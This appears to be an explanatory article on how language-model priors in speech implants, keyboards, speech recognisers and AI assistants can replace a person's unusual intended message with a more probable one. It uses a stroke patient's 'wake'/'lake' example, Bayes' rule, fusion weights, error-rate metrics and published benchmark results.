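# When AI interpreters of human intent overwrite what the person actually meant

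## What does it mean to decode a person's intent, and to overwrite it?

A decoder is a system that turns evidence about a person's intention, such as brain signals, keystrokes or a written request, into words or actions. The evidence is nearly always incomplete, so decoders fill the gaps with guesses based on what people usually say or want. For example, a woman who lost her speech to a stroke might talk through a brain implant. Her nephew asks where she would like to go this afternoon. She tries to say "Take me to the wake", because a friend has died and his family is receiving visitors, but the loudspeaker plays "Take me to the lake". It is a warm day, so the request seems plausible to her nephew, and he goes to find the car keys.

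The sentence he heard sounded normal. "Lake" and "wake" differ by one consonant, so the brain signals for them may well look alike, and people ask to go to the lake more often than to a wake. The decoder replaced an unusual request with a likely one. To say exactly what went wrong, we need to separate what came from the woman from what the system filled in because it was likely, and define "what she meant".

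### Evidence and prior in three kinds of system

The evidence is the part of the input that comes from the person on this occasion. The prior is the system's prediction before it receives that evidence, usually learned from what many people say or do.

The evidence for a speech brain-computer interface (speech BCI) is brain activity from attempted or imagined speech, which the device turns into text or sound. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, distinguish attempted speech, a deliberate effort to articulate, from imagined speech, which involves no articulation but still aims to communicate. Internal speech is private thought that involves neither articulation nor an aim to communicate, so it is not evidence of a message even if a sensor picks it up. The paper also describes how an idea becomes speech,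 from meaning to words to sounds to mouth movements. Most speech BCIs read the sound and movement stages, so they confuse "wake" with "lake" more easily than with "funeral". The prior is a language model, which gives each sequence of words a probability. In the system that *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (2026) describes, each candidate sentence gets one score for how well it fits the phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) in the brain signal and another for how probable its words are. The system adds the scores, using a number called the fusion weight to set how much the prior counts relative to the evidence, and speaks the candidate with the best total.

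In predictive text, the evidence is the keys a person hits, including sloppy taps that land between two letters. The prior is a store of common words and phrases, sometimes adjusted to the user's past typing. When a keyboard suggests the next word before the user has typed any of its letters, it has no direct evidence about that word and relies on the preceding words and the prior.

With an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, the evidence is the request and whatever the person attaches to it. The prior is what people who write such requests generally want, which the model learned in training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells Claude to look for "the most plausible interpretation" of what people want, and what is plausible depends on the prior. The document gives examples of reading a request too literally and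 too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so offering only one can be too literal. Someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably does not want its content rewritten, so substantive edits would be too liberal.

An assistant's memory of a user is also part of the prior, because it came from the same person but on an earlier occasion. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the October 2026 revision of OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In Mowshowitz's summary, models should adjust to a user's history without letting it override the details of the request.

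The decoder in *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026), which works from magnetic fields measured outside the head, scores each word "from neural evidence alone" before a language model adds its own scores. Researchers can therefore see what the evidence would have produced without the language model. They can't make the same comparison with an assistant, because a single network both reads the request and supplies the expectations about what it means.

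### Four things a person can mean

"What she meant" can refer to the exact words the woman tried to say, the message they convey, the goal behind that message, or what she would endorse on reflection if she knew the relevant facts. An output can match one of these and not another.

Suppose the woman doesn't know that the family has moved the wake from a pub to the daughter's house. "Drive me to the wake" changes her words but keeps her message. "Take me to the wake," the sentence she attempted, keeps both, but she may still end up at the pub. "Take me to his daughter's house" serves her goal, though she didn't try to say it. Now suppose she has a fever, has forgotten that a newborn will be there, and would stay home if anyone reminded her. "I'd rather stay in today" might match what she would endorse on reflection, but it would be a fabrication if it came out of her loudspeaker.

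Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes similar distinctions for AI in general. An agent could follow a person's instructions, which taken literally correspond to the exact words. It could follow her expressed intentions, which cover the message and much of the goal. Or it could follow her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she were rational and informed. Gabriel also considers her interests and moral values, but those concern what is good for her or right to do, not what she meant.

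Gabriel's remaining candidate is revealed preference, what a person's behaviour shows she prefers. It is better understood as a source of priors than as another sense of meaning. Gabriel urges caution with it because many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. He also notes that behaviour reveals only the choices people have actually faced, so it is a poor guide to rare situations such as a friend's wake.

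Different fields aim to decode different senses of intent. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) treat exact wording, the sound of the voice and meaning as separate goals for a brain decoder. They argue that exact transcription, reconstruction of meaning and picking the right item from a list need different tests, even though all three can produce text.

Companies that build assistants want them to look further beyond a person's literal words. Anthropic asks Claude to attend to immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and "background desiderata", the standards a person would not think to mention, such as keeping a program in the language it is already written in. In its example of a final goal, a user who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. OpenAI's *An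 updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October revision, also calls for models to go beyond specific instructions "while remaining faithful to human intent".

The reflective sense is the riskiest to act on because the person has not yet reflected. A Model Spec passage quoted by Mowshowitz allows a model to suggest that a user might regret sending an angry email. The model must not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made. Whether a system should ever depart from the input on such grounds is a separate dispute.

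### Repairs, regressions and overwriting

Faithfulness is how closely the output matches what this person intended, not how fluent or likely it is. Because intention has four senses, anyone who claims an output is faithful needs to say which sense they mean. A transcript can be faithful to the words, while an assistant's finished task can be faithful only to a message or a goal.

Overwriting means replacing what the person intended with a more probable output because the prior favoured it. Speech researchers already use the word. *A Fusion-Aware Two-Stage Framework for Mispronunciation Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) describes software that finds pronunciation errors in spoken Arabic. Its designers gave priority to the sound evidence so that errors would not be "overwritten by linguistic priors". A prior that corrected those errors would hide what the software is meant to find.

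Not every change a prior makes is overwriting. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, sort cases by comparing a decoder's best guess from the evidence alone with its best guess after the prior is added. Their categories apply to the intended sentence "Take me to the wake" as follows.

| Evidence alone | With the prior | Name |
|---|---|---|
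| Take knee to the wake | Take me to the wake | Repair |
| Take me to the wake | Take me to the lake | Regression |
| Take me to the wabe | Take me to the lake | Residual error |

In a repair, the evidence alone gives a wrong output and the prior corrects it. In a regression, the evidence alone gives the right output and the prior makes it wrong. This is the clearest form of overwriting, since removing the prior would have restored the woman's sentence. In a residual error, the output is wrong both before and after the prior is applied. Blame is harder to assign there because the output was already wrong without the prior, but the prior may still have changed it in a way that matters. In the last row, it turned a non-word into a request that the nephew can act on.

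That matters because the nephew never sees the intended sentence. He can only check whether what he hears makes sense as English and as a thing to want on a warm afternoon. "Take me to the wabe" makes no sense, so he asks again, but he accepts "Take me to the lake". A language model favours outputs that pass his check because it learned from the same habits of speech that he relies on. The errors left after the prior is applied therefore tend to lack the oddities that would prompt a question. This argument is based on the information a listener has, not on measurements of how often listeners are fooled. A nephew who knew about the funeral might have caught the mistake.

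The woman herself can tell at once that the output is wrong if she can hear it, but she also needs a quick way to object. A system could help by flagging outputs with low confidence scores, though Zhang and Liu point out that an error with a high score can pass unflagged, leaving the user to catch it. Sankaran and colleagues note that when a device produces sound while the person is still attempting the sentence, there may be no time to correct an error before others hear it. She then has to produce a second sentence to correct the first.

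### Decoding and suggestion

In the cases so far, the system has chosen the words. A system can also change a message by influencing which words the person chooses. Sankaran and colleagues compare these two uses of a language model to autocorrect and autocomplete, which correspond to decoding and suggestion.

When a system decodes a person's intent, the person learns what it chose only afterwards, if at all. The language model can act at different stages. In some speech BCIs, it reinterprets word probabilities that the decoder has already calculated. In another design, it first generates a set of possible continuations, and the system uses brain activity to choose among them. This design cannot output a sentence that the model never generated, however clear the brain signal is.

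When a system suggests words, the person still chooses whether to use them. Say the woman has got as far as "Take me to the" and her screen shows "lake", "shops" and "doctor". She is tired, the lake sounds pleasant, and she picks it. The system has made no decoding error, because the output matches what she intended when she chose. Yet without the list she would have asked for the wake. The suggestions changed her intention as well as her words, so comparing the output with her intention will not reveal the change. Detecting it requires comparing what people write with and without suggestions. That comparison does not settle who should count as the author of the result.

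The same software can either decode what a person means or suggest it. A keyboard decodes when it replaces a word as the user presses the space bar, but only suggests when it shows that word in a bar above the keys. Similarly, an assistant that drafts an email for approval is suggesting, while one that sends the email has decoded the request into an action. Approval means less when the person doesn't read the draft.

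### Counting errors

The usual measure for decoded text is the word error rate (WER). It is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the output into the intended sentence, divided by the number of words intended. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. Character and phoneme error rates apply the same method to smaller units. The choice partly depends on the writing system. *Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition* (2026) uses word error rate for English, German, Spanish and French, and character error rate for Mandarin and Japanese, which do not normally put spaces between words.

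"Take me to the wake" has 5 words, 19 characters counting spaces, and 12 phonemes. Three imperfect outputs score as follows.

| Output | Word error rate | Character error rate | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take me to the lake | 1/5 = 20% | 1/19 = 5% | 1/12 = 8% |
| Drive me to the wake | 1/5 = 20% | 4/19 = 21% | 4/12 = 33% |
| Tayk mee to the wake | 2/5 = 40% | 3/19 = 16% | 0/12 = 0% |

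The misspelled version has the highest word error rate, yet anyone who reads it aloud will understand it. "Drive me to the wake" would have got the woman to her friend's family, but it has the same word error rate as the sentence that sent her to the lake, and its character and phoneme error rates are about four times as high. All three rates measure how closely a sentence matches the exact words, so a sentence can have a low error rate and still lose the message entirely.

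## How can a prior raise accuracy and still lose unusual messages?

An error rate averages over all the messages a person sends, and most of those are ordinary. A prior can therefore lower the error rate by helping the decoder with ordinary messages, even if the decoder then gets every unusual one wrong.

### The odds

Suppose the woman's decoder chooses between only two sentences, "Take me to the lake" and "Take me to the wake", and people mean the first 50 times as often as the second. Whichever sentence she attempts, the brain signal points to the right one 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%. A signal for either sentence therefore favours it by 4 to 1.

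Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × strength of the signal

The odds on the lake rise to 200 to 1 (50 × 4) if the signal points to the lake and fall to 12.5 to 1 (50 ÷ 4) if it points to the wake. The lake is the more likely request in both cases, so a decoder that picks the more likely sentence always outputs "lake". These are the results over 5,100 requests.

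| | Lake intended (5,000) | Wake intended (100) | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal alone | 4,000 right (80%) | 80 right (80%) | 4,080 right (80%) |
| Signal and prior | 5,000 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 5,000 right (98%) |

The prior corrects 1,000 misread messages, but it also causes 80 of the woman's 100 requests for the wake to be misread. The other 20 were misread without the prior and still are. Average accuracy rises from 80% to 98%, but she can no longer ask for the wake.

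Of the 1,080 signals that point to "wake", 1,000 are false alarms, so the decoder is right to choose "lake" each time if all errors are equally bad, as word error rate assumes. But if sending her to the lake when she meant the wake is more than 12.5 times as bad as the reverse, the decoder should output "wake" whenever the signal points there.

### The fusion weight

Practical decoders usually add scores instead of multiplying odds. Each score is the logarithm of a probability, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities:

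fused score = evidence score + fusion weight × prior score

Speech engineers call this shallow fusion. *A Comparison of Techniques for Language Model Integration in Encoder-Decoder Speech Recognition* (2018) describes the basic version, in which a separately trained language model contributes its score only during decoding, not during training.

When the signal points to "wake", the evidence gives that word a lead of ln 4, about 1.39, but the prior gives "lake" a lead of ln 50, about 3.91. With a fusion weight of 1, which reproduces Bayes' rule, "lake" wins by 2.53. "Wake" wins only if the weight is below ln 4 / ln 50, about 0.35.

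In this example, the decoder follows the signal and gets 80% of both requests right when the weight is below 0.35, but always outputs "lake" when the weight is higher. Real signals vary in strength from one attempt to the next, so the weight determines how strong a signal must be for an unusual message to get through. The decoder raises the prior odds to the power of the weight. At a weight of 0.5, a signal for the wake must be stronger than about 7 to 1, the square root of 50. It must be stronger than 50 to 1 at a weight of 1, and 2,500 to 1 at a weight of 2.

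*Language model fusion for streaming end to end speech recognition* (2021) notes that results are sensitive to the weight and that developers usually have to try many values to find a good one. If they keep the value with the best average accuracy, it will be above 0.35 in the woman's case, and the wake will disappear although nobody decided to remove it.

Giving the prior too much weight eventually lowers average accuracy as well. Zhang and Liu varied the weight of a language model in a task that matched brain recordings to clips of speech. When the model was given the true preceding words, it raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points at a weight of 0.5 but by only 9.2 points at a weight of 1. When it had to rely on the decoder's guesses about those words, it raised accuracy by 1.25 points at a weight of 0.15 but lowered it by 0.69 points at 0.5, where it introduced more errors than it corrected.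 Bayes' rule justifies a weight of 1 only if the decoder's and the language model's scores are both accurate probabilities, and a language model working from wrong guesses doesn't produce those.

Setting the prior's weight to zero doesn't always remove it. Many speech recognisers are single networks that learn which words tend to follow which while being trained to turn sound into text. *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2023) treats such a network as containing an internal language model whose weight developers can't adjust. Switching off the external language model therefore leaves part of the prior in place, so a comparison "with and without the prior" can miss some of the overwriting.

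### Stronger evidence, or a second candidate

Better evidence helps the rare message only once it is strong enough to outweigh the prior. If engineers improve the signal from 80% to 95% accuracy, it favours the right sentence 19 to 1. That is still less than the prior's 50 to 1, so at a weight of 1 the decoder still gets the woman's request about the wake wrong. It starts to get her request right when the signal's accuracy passes 50 in 51, about 98%. At 99% accuracy, the signal favours the right sentence 99 to 1, and the decoder gets 99% of both requests right.

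She could also repeat herself. If the errors on each attempt are independent, three signals for the wake favour it by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is enough. But all three will be correct only 51% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, because she makes nearly the same mouth movements each time.

The system could also show her both sentences and let her choose. If it always does this, it can recover every request for the wake, but she has to choose every time she speaks. It could instead ask only when the signal and the prior disagree. In the example, that means 1,080 questions in 5,100 requests, about one in five. If she always chooses correctly, this recovers 80 of the 100 requests for the wake and raises overall accuracy to 99.6%. She will still have to answer "lake" to most of the questions, which may frustrate her.

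When there are thousands of possible sentences, a short list helps only if it includes the right one. In 46.6% of the errors left after fusion in one of Zhang and Liu's datasets, the evidence alone had ranked the right candidate below 20th. A list of the five candidates ranked highest by the evidence would have left out the right candidate in every one of those cases.

### Which messages are at risk

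A message is at risk of being lost when the evidence barely distinguishes it from a much more likely one. "Take me to the funeral" and "Take me to the wake" are both uncommon requests, but the first is safer because few popular destinations sound like "funeral".

Names and technical terms often meet both conditions. According to *PMF-CEC* (2025), speech recognisers often replace rare words, including names from a user's contact list, with more common words that sound similar. Negations are vulnerable because a small sound can reverse the meaning, as in "I can feel my foot" and "I can't feel my foot". The sentence that people say less often is more likely to be misheard. A joke may depend on an unexpected word, which a language model that has learned the usual phrase will tend to replace with the usual one. An abrupt change of topic is risky because the prior depends on what came before. After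 ten minutes of talk about swimming, the odds on the lake may be well above 50 to 1.

Sometimes the unusual form is the information someone needs. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) tested whether recognisers could detect the mistakes Dutch children made when reading aloud. One child said "zoort", which is not a word, and the recogniser wrote "soort", which means "kind". A teacher relying on that transcript would think the child had read correctly.

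### Measured cases in speech recognition

An average error rate can hide a higher error rate on important words, such as street names. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) recorded 78 people in the United States saying "I'm on" followed by the name of a San Francisco boulevard. Across 15 commercial and open speech models, 44% of the names were transcribed incorrectly. OpenAI's Whisper-Large had a word error rate of 14% on these recordings but got 27% of the street names wrong, and the street name is the word a taxi dispatcher needs.

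The prior explains only part of this, because some names are also hard to tell apart by ear. When the researchers gave some of the models a list of all 29 possible names, which should have removed most of the disadvantage of being rare, average accuracy was still only 76%. One model turned "Font" into "Bont", even though "Bont" is not a more common word.

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, isolated the damage better by counting repairs and new errors separately. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, to correct its own draft transcripts, once with the audio and once from the text alone. It introduced errors into 13–32% of the error-free drafts when it lacked the audio, depending on the set of recordings, and into 1–3% when it had it. Yet on medical dictation the word error rate fell by 0.88 percentage points without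 the audio and by 0.79 points with it, so the averages alone would have given no reason to supply the audio.

In one case, the text-only correction made the transcript worse by changing "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". In a related test, Gemini corrected the output of another recogniser, which had written "oxyconosol" for oxiconazole, an antifungal drug. Without the audio, Gemini changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. Like the change from "wabe" to "lake", this replaced an obvious error with one that a reader could act on.

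The experiment used different instructions in its two conditions, so the audio may not explain the whole difference in results. Some of the "errors" were also only changes of spelling. A second model, Voxtral, rarely edited its drafts and did not show the same pattern, so the risk depends on how readily a model makes changes.

A language model can also help a speech recogniser identify rare words. In *Improving Rare Word Recognition with LM-aware MWER Training* (2022), adding one cut the word error rate from 15.7% to 10.3% on a rare-word test, but only from 6.4% to 6.3% on another test. This is probably because the language model had learned words from text that were rare in the recogniser's training audio. In *Improving accuracy of rare words for RNN-Transducer through unigram shallow fusion* (2020), giving a fixed bonus to about 200,000 uncommon words improved recognition of rare words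 without worsening results on the general test. A prior puts a message at risk when it ranks that message below a similar-sounding alternative, and developers can sometimes change the ranking.

### Accents and dialects

A language model trained mostly on standard writing gives the grammar and vocabulary of minority dialects a low probability. *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words* (2025) describes how automatic correction can push a transcript towards formal written language, away from what the speaker said. A recogniser trained on few speakers of a dialect also gets weaker evidence from their pronunciation, so the transcript depends more on the prior.

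Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten models on more than 300 varieties of English. The smallest Whisper model's word error rate was 244% higher for non-native speakers than for native speakers. The medium-sized model's was 504% higher. The larger model made fewer errors for both groups, but the relative reduction was larger for native speakers. In one collection of recordings, the error rate fell from 3.6% to 1.0% for native speakers and from 11.9% to 4.6% for non-native speakers.

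Everyone in that collection read the same paragraph, so the gap must come mainly from how well the recogniser handles different pronunciations. In ordinary conversation, differences in wording could widen it. Roll and Graham also cite Koenecke and colleagues, who found that commercial recognisers had nearly twice the word error rate for Black speakers as for White speakers.

### A population's habits and one person's

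The 50 to 1 odds are for people in general. An undertaker might ask for a wake as often as a lake, and then a signal of 4 to 1 would be enough to decide between them. A prior learned from a whole population gives everyone the same starting odds, so it works best for people who talk like the average person.

Keyboard research gives some idea of how much a personal prior improves accuracy. In *Effects of Language Modeling and its Personalization on Touchscreen Typing Performance*, Fowler, Partridge and colleagues (2015) simulated sloppy typing of real emails written by employees of the energy company Enron. When each tap was read literally, 38.4% of words were wrong. A language model trained on web text cut that to 5.7%, and adapting it to each person's earlier emails cut it to 4.6%. *Language Model Personalization for Improved Touchscreen Typing* (2023) reports a larger benefit from newer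 methods, a 36% relative reduction in word errors for 44 simulated users. Neither result shows how real users respond when a keyboard changes a word they typed correctly. Because users notice these false corrections so readily, Fowler and colleagues did examine the trade-off between them and total errors.

A personal prior mostly helps with things that a person says often, such as a colleague's surname or a favourite slang word. It does little for the woman's request if she has never asked to go to a wake before. If she goes to the lake every Sunday, her history makes the interpreter even more likely to choose "lake". Knowing that her friend died this week would help, but her habits don't contain that information.

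A system can also let people adjust the prior's influence as they type. Weir, Pohl and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertain Text Entry on Mobile Devices*, built a keyboard that treats a harder press as a more certain one, which gives the language model less room to change the letter. They intended it for slang, mixed languages and words missing from the model's training text. With this control, people entered phrases containing unknown words faster. They could type casually most of the time and press hard when they expected the keyboard to change what they typed.

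### Human listeners do it too

People also replace unlikely sentences with likelier ones. Psychologists explain this with a theory called noisy-channel comprehension, in which a listener assumes that errors may have occurred between what the speaker meant and what the listener heard. The listener then considers both how probable each possible sentence is and how easily it could have turned into the one heard. This is Bayes' rule again, with the heard sentence as the evidence.

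Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested this with sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which literally means that the candle receives the daughter. They asked readers questions such as whether the daughter had received something. According to Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy-Channel Inference*, about 50–60% of answers are literal for implausible sentences of this kind, compared with nearly 100% for plausible ones. Many readers had in effect supplied a missing "to".

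Readers changed the meaning of a sentence much less often when doing so required more edits. *Decoding 'noisy' language in daily life* (MIT News, 2013) reported that people kept the literal meaning about 97% of the time when a sentence needed two changes to make sense. Gibson and colleagues also found that readers reinterpreted sentences more often when the surrounding sentences contained errors, and less often when strange meanings were common.

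In *It's not What You Say but How You Say It*, Poliak used only plausible sentences, because nonsense about candles might encourage unusual reading strategies. The experiments were in Russian, where a verb ending can show who did what even when the object comes first. For example, the equivalent of "Charlie saw Rachel" with a feminine ending on the verb means that Rachel saw Charlie. Readers took sentences in the usual order literally at least 96% of the time, but those in the rarer order only 50% to 85% of the time, depending on which letters would have to change and whether other sentences contained errors. Unusual word order was therefore enough to make readers sometimes overwrite a plausible meaning.

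Researchers disagree about the cause. In four German experiments that used yes-or-no questions, Bader and Meng found that readers often reinterpreted implausible sentences when the object came first but seldom when the subject did. In a fifth, they asked people to correct implausible sentences, and people often swapped the nouns. Bader and Meng describe a dispute over whether people misunderstand such sentences or understand them correctly but make a mistake when answering the question. *Alternative theories to (and evidence for) Gibson et al. (2013)'s Noisy-Channel Inference* (Fang, 2023) challenges some of the key assumptions of noisy-channel theory. The experimenters wrote the sentences themselves, so there was no speaker whose intention a reader could recover or miss. Poliak therefore calls the answers "literal" or "non-literal" rather than right or wrong.

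These findings are a reasonable defence of using a prior, since a decoder that took every signal at face value would interpret the woman's signals less accurately than her nephew does. They give less support to a fixed fusion weight, because human readers relied less on their expectations when the text was clean or when odd sentences kept turning up, and a decoder with a fixed weight doesn't make that adjustment.

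A listener's mistake also leaves the speaker's words intact. If the woman could still say "wake" aloud and her nephew misheard it, a neighbour might hear it correctly and tell him. If the decoder changes "wake" to "lake", everyone hears only "lake", spoken in her voice. Even when the decoder gets "wake" right, the nephew still applies his own expectations to what he hears from the loudspeaker, so either the decoder's prior or his own can cause an unusual request to be lost.

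## How much do speech implants rely on a language model?

Speech implants rely heavily on a language model. When researchers have decoded the same recordings with and without one, there were 1.4 to 2.4 times as many errors without it. Those comparisons measure only the net change in errors, so they don't show how often the model replaced a correct reading with a wrong one. Few studies publish both the number of errors the model fixed and the number it introduced, but one implant study gives enough figures to calculate them.

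### From electrodes to a sentence

*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that many later systems follow. The participant, called T12, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the muscles, and can no longer speak intelligibly. Surgeons placed four small grids of electrodes in her brain. The two useful grids sit in an area that controls the jaw, lips, tongue and larynx.

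While she tries to speak, a neural network reads the activity at those electrodes. Every 80 milliseconds it outputs a probability for each of 39 English phonemes, for the silence between words, and for a "blank" that means no new sound. At her average speed of 62 words a minute, "Take me to the wake" would take nearly five seconds and produce about 60 sets of probabilities for its 12 phonemes. This output is mostly evidence from her brain activity, although a network trained on English sentences also learns some patterns of English.

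A search program then looks for the words that best explain those probabilities. It gets pronunciations from a dictionary and scores word sequences with an n-gram model, a simple language model that predicts each word from the few before it. A 3-gram model uses the previous two words and a 5-gram model uses the previous four. There are too many possible sentences to try, so the program extends a limited number of partial sentences and discards the lowest-scoring ones as it goes. T12 sees the current top-scoring word sequence on a screen, and it can change as more phonemes are decoded.

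Newer systems pass the best candidate sentences, often 100 of them, to a large language model, which scores each one as a whole. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) says the best current systems share this reliance on an external language model. A text-to-speech program reads the highest-scoring sentence aloud. In the implant described in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the synthetic voice imitates the participant's own.

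The published settings for that participant, T15, show how heavily the prior can count. According to *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring*, the search multiplies the evidence score by 0.3 and adds the n-gram score at full strength, equivalent to a fusion weight of about 3.3. If the prior favoured the lake by 50 to 1, a signal for the wake would have to be stronger than 460,000 to 1. The true requirement is probably much lower, because the search adds up many overlapping readings of each sound as if they were independent. This exaggerates the evidence score, and multiplying by 0.3 partly corrects for it. In the paper's tuning without a large language model, 0.3 also gave the lowest word error rate.

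### Where a correct reading can get lost

Even if the network gives the right phonemes for "Take me to the wake" a good score, each word must also be in the system's dictionary. *LightBeam* (Feghhi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that gives a score of minus infinity to any string of phonemes that cannot form part of a listed word. A dictionary of 100,000 words will include "wake", but it may not include a family nickname or an invented word. The system can't output an unlisted word, however clearly the person attempts it.

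Discarding partial sentences can also remove the right one. The search deletes a partial sentence once its score falls too far below the highest score, and cannot restore it whatever the person says next. Sentences that begin strangely and only make sense at the end are most at risk.

Phonemes can't distinguish words that sound alike. Feghhi and colleagues give the example "They're happy". Because "there" is more common than "they're", a decoder that chooses each word as soon as it arrives can never write that sentence. Their decoder keeps several possible spellings until later words help it choose. The mistake would look odd on a screen, but a listener would hardly notice it if the sentence were played aloud.

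A large language model that rescores a list of candidates can recover the correct sentence only if it is on the list. In the *Jev* study's 1,397 sentences from T15, the search ranked the correct sentence first 68% of the time and included it among its 100 candidates 89% of the time, so rescoring could not recover the other 11%. For most of these, the closest candidate was probably slightly wrong, since the closest candidates on the lists had a word error rate of only 2.5%. The figures don't show how many correct sentences were missing because of the brain signal and how many because the dictionary, the 3-gram model or the search excluded them.

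Rescoring can then move a correct sentence out of first place. The *Jev* study asked the model for the "most fluent, natural English sentence", which may not be the sentence the person attempted. The study lists the wording of this instruction as a limitation. It reports that when the two sentences differed, Jev, the commercial model it tested, picked the attempted sentence more often than the most fluent one.

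In some research systems, a language model writes the final sentence instead of choosing it. The model reads the outputs of several decoders and can produce a sentence that none of them proposed. It can therefore recover a sentence that the search discarded, but it can also make one up. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) includes "who said what" among the questions that language models raise for these devices.

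### Accuracy with and without the language model

The largest published difference between error rates with and without a language model comes from an early system with a 50-word vocabulary. *Neuroprosthesis for Decoding Speech in a Paralyzed Person with Anarthria* (Moses, Metzger and colleagues, 2021) describes its use by a man who had lost his speech to a stroke 16 years earlier. A neural network predicted each word he attempted from activity on the surface of his brain. In separate tests on single words, it was right 47.1% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. When he attempted sentences, a language model trained on sentences made from the same 50 words helped choose the most likely sequence, which cut the median word error rate from 60.5% to 25.6%. Random sentences from the language model had a median error rate of 92.1%, so the model was of little use without his brain signals.

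Willett and colleagues' network outputs phonemes, so they don't give a word error rate without a language model, but they report that the network got 19.7% of phonemes wrong. If those errors were independent, all 12 phonemes of "Take me to the wake" would be right only about 7% of the time. Yet with a language model and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the complete system had a word error rate of 23.8%. When the researchers later reprocessed the same phoneme probabilities with a better language model, the word error rate fell to 17.4%.

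Restricting the vocabulary had an even larger effect. In tests with only 50 words, the phoneme error rate was slightly worse, at 21.4%, but the word error rate was 9.1%. Because the test sentences were different, the researchers also decoded the 50-word recordings with increasingly large vocabularies, and most of the advantage was gone by about 1,000 words. A 50-word vocabulary is an extreme prior because it gives every other word a probability of zero, so a user could say "wake" only if it was on the list.

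Researchers describe this dependence differently. Willett and colleagues argue that good performance is "not overly reliant on a language model", because the raw phonemes often formed sensible sequences. Feghhi and colleagues say that networks of this kind "heavily rely" on one because there is so little brain data to train them on. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the raw output is far better than noise but is seldom a finished sentence.

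A language model may have less to offer in Mandarin. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, decoded whole syllables from a woman who could still speak and had electrodes in place for epilepsy treatment. In the sentence test, neural decoding alone got 61.5% of characters right (99% confidence interval 50.0–73.1%), and adding a 3-gram model raised this to 73.1% (61.5–80.8%). The test was small, and the intervals overlap considerably. The researchers explain that a long English word contains redundant sounds that help a language model correct a mistake. A Mandarin character has one to four phonemes, and changing one often produces another real syllable.

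The most recent comparison, in *Brain2Speech-Net* (Chandra, Cai and colleagues, 2026), uses T12's recordings. It tested several systems with the same neural network design and measured how accurately speech recognition software transcribed the speech they produced. Systems that first produced text with a 5-gram model had a word error rate of 22.9%, or 20.6% when a large language model was added. The paper's own system, which never produces text, had a rate of 47.2%. It differs in other ways too, so the language model may not account for the whole gap.

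| System | What counts as an error | Without a language model | With a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses and colleagues | Words, 50-word vocabulary | 60.5% | 25.6% |
| Qian and colleagues | Mandarin characters | 38.5% | 26.9% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Words in synthetic speech | 47.2% | 20.6% |

### The Brain-to-Text benchmarks

Two public competitions let researchers compare decoders on the same recordings. Brain-to-Text '24 uses 12,100 sentences that T12 tried to say over four months, and Brain-to-Text '25 uses 10,948 that T15 tried to say over 20 months. Both participants copied sentences from a screen, so the organisers know which words each participant intended.

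*Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (Willett, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning entry cut the word error rate from the organisers' 9.7% to 5.8%. The largest gains came from training several neural decoders and having a fine-tuned large language model merge their sentences. The winning team's improved neural network reached about 8.1% with the usual language models. Using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, to merge the output of ten such networks lowered this to 5.8%.

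Chandra and colleagues say that much of the progress on the benchmark came from language modelling rather than from extracting more information from the brain. They cite *Brain-to-Text Decoding with Context-Aware Neural Representations and Large Language Models* (2024), which describes the winning system. The figures partly support this, since merging the outputs of ten networks accounts for about 2.3 of the 3.9 points gained. But the networks make different mistakes, so comparing their outputs also makes better use of the evidence. After the competition closed, another team got from 9.7% to 8.0% by changing only the neural network and its training.

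Merging can also add errors. The team that first tried it found that the language model sometimes added unwanted introductions or invented text, which occasionally pushed the error rate above the baseline. Fine-tuning eliminated this problem. The winners gave GPT-3.5 the decoded phonemes along with the candidate sentences so that it could undo mistakes made by the earlier language models. Without the phonemes, it would have had only sentences that those models had already shaped.

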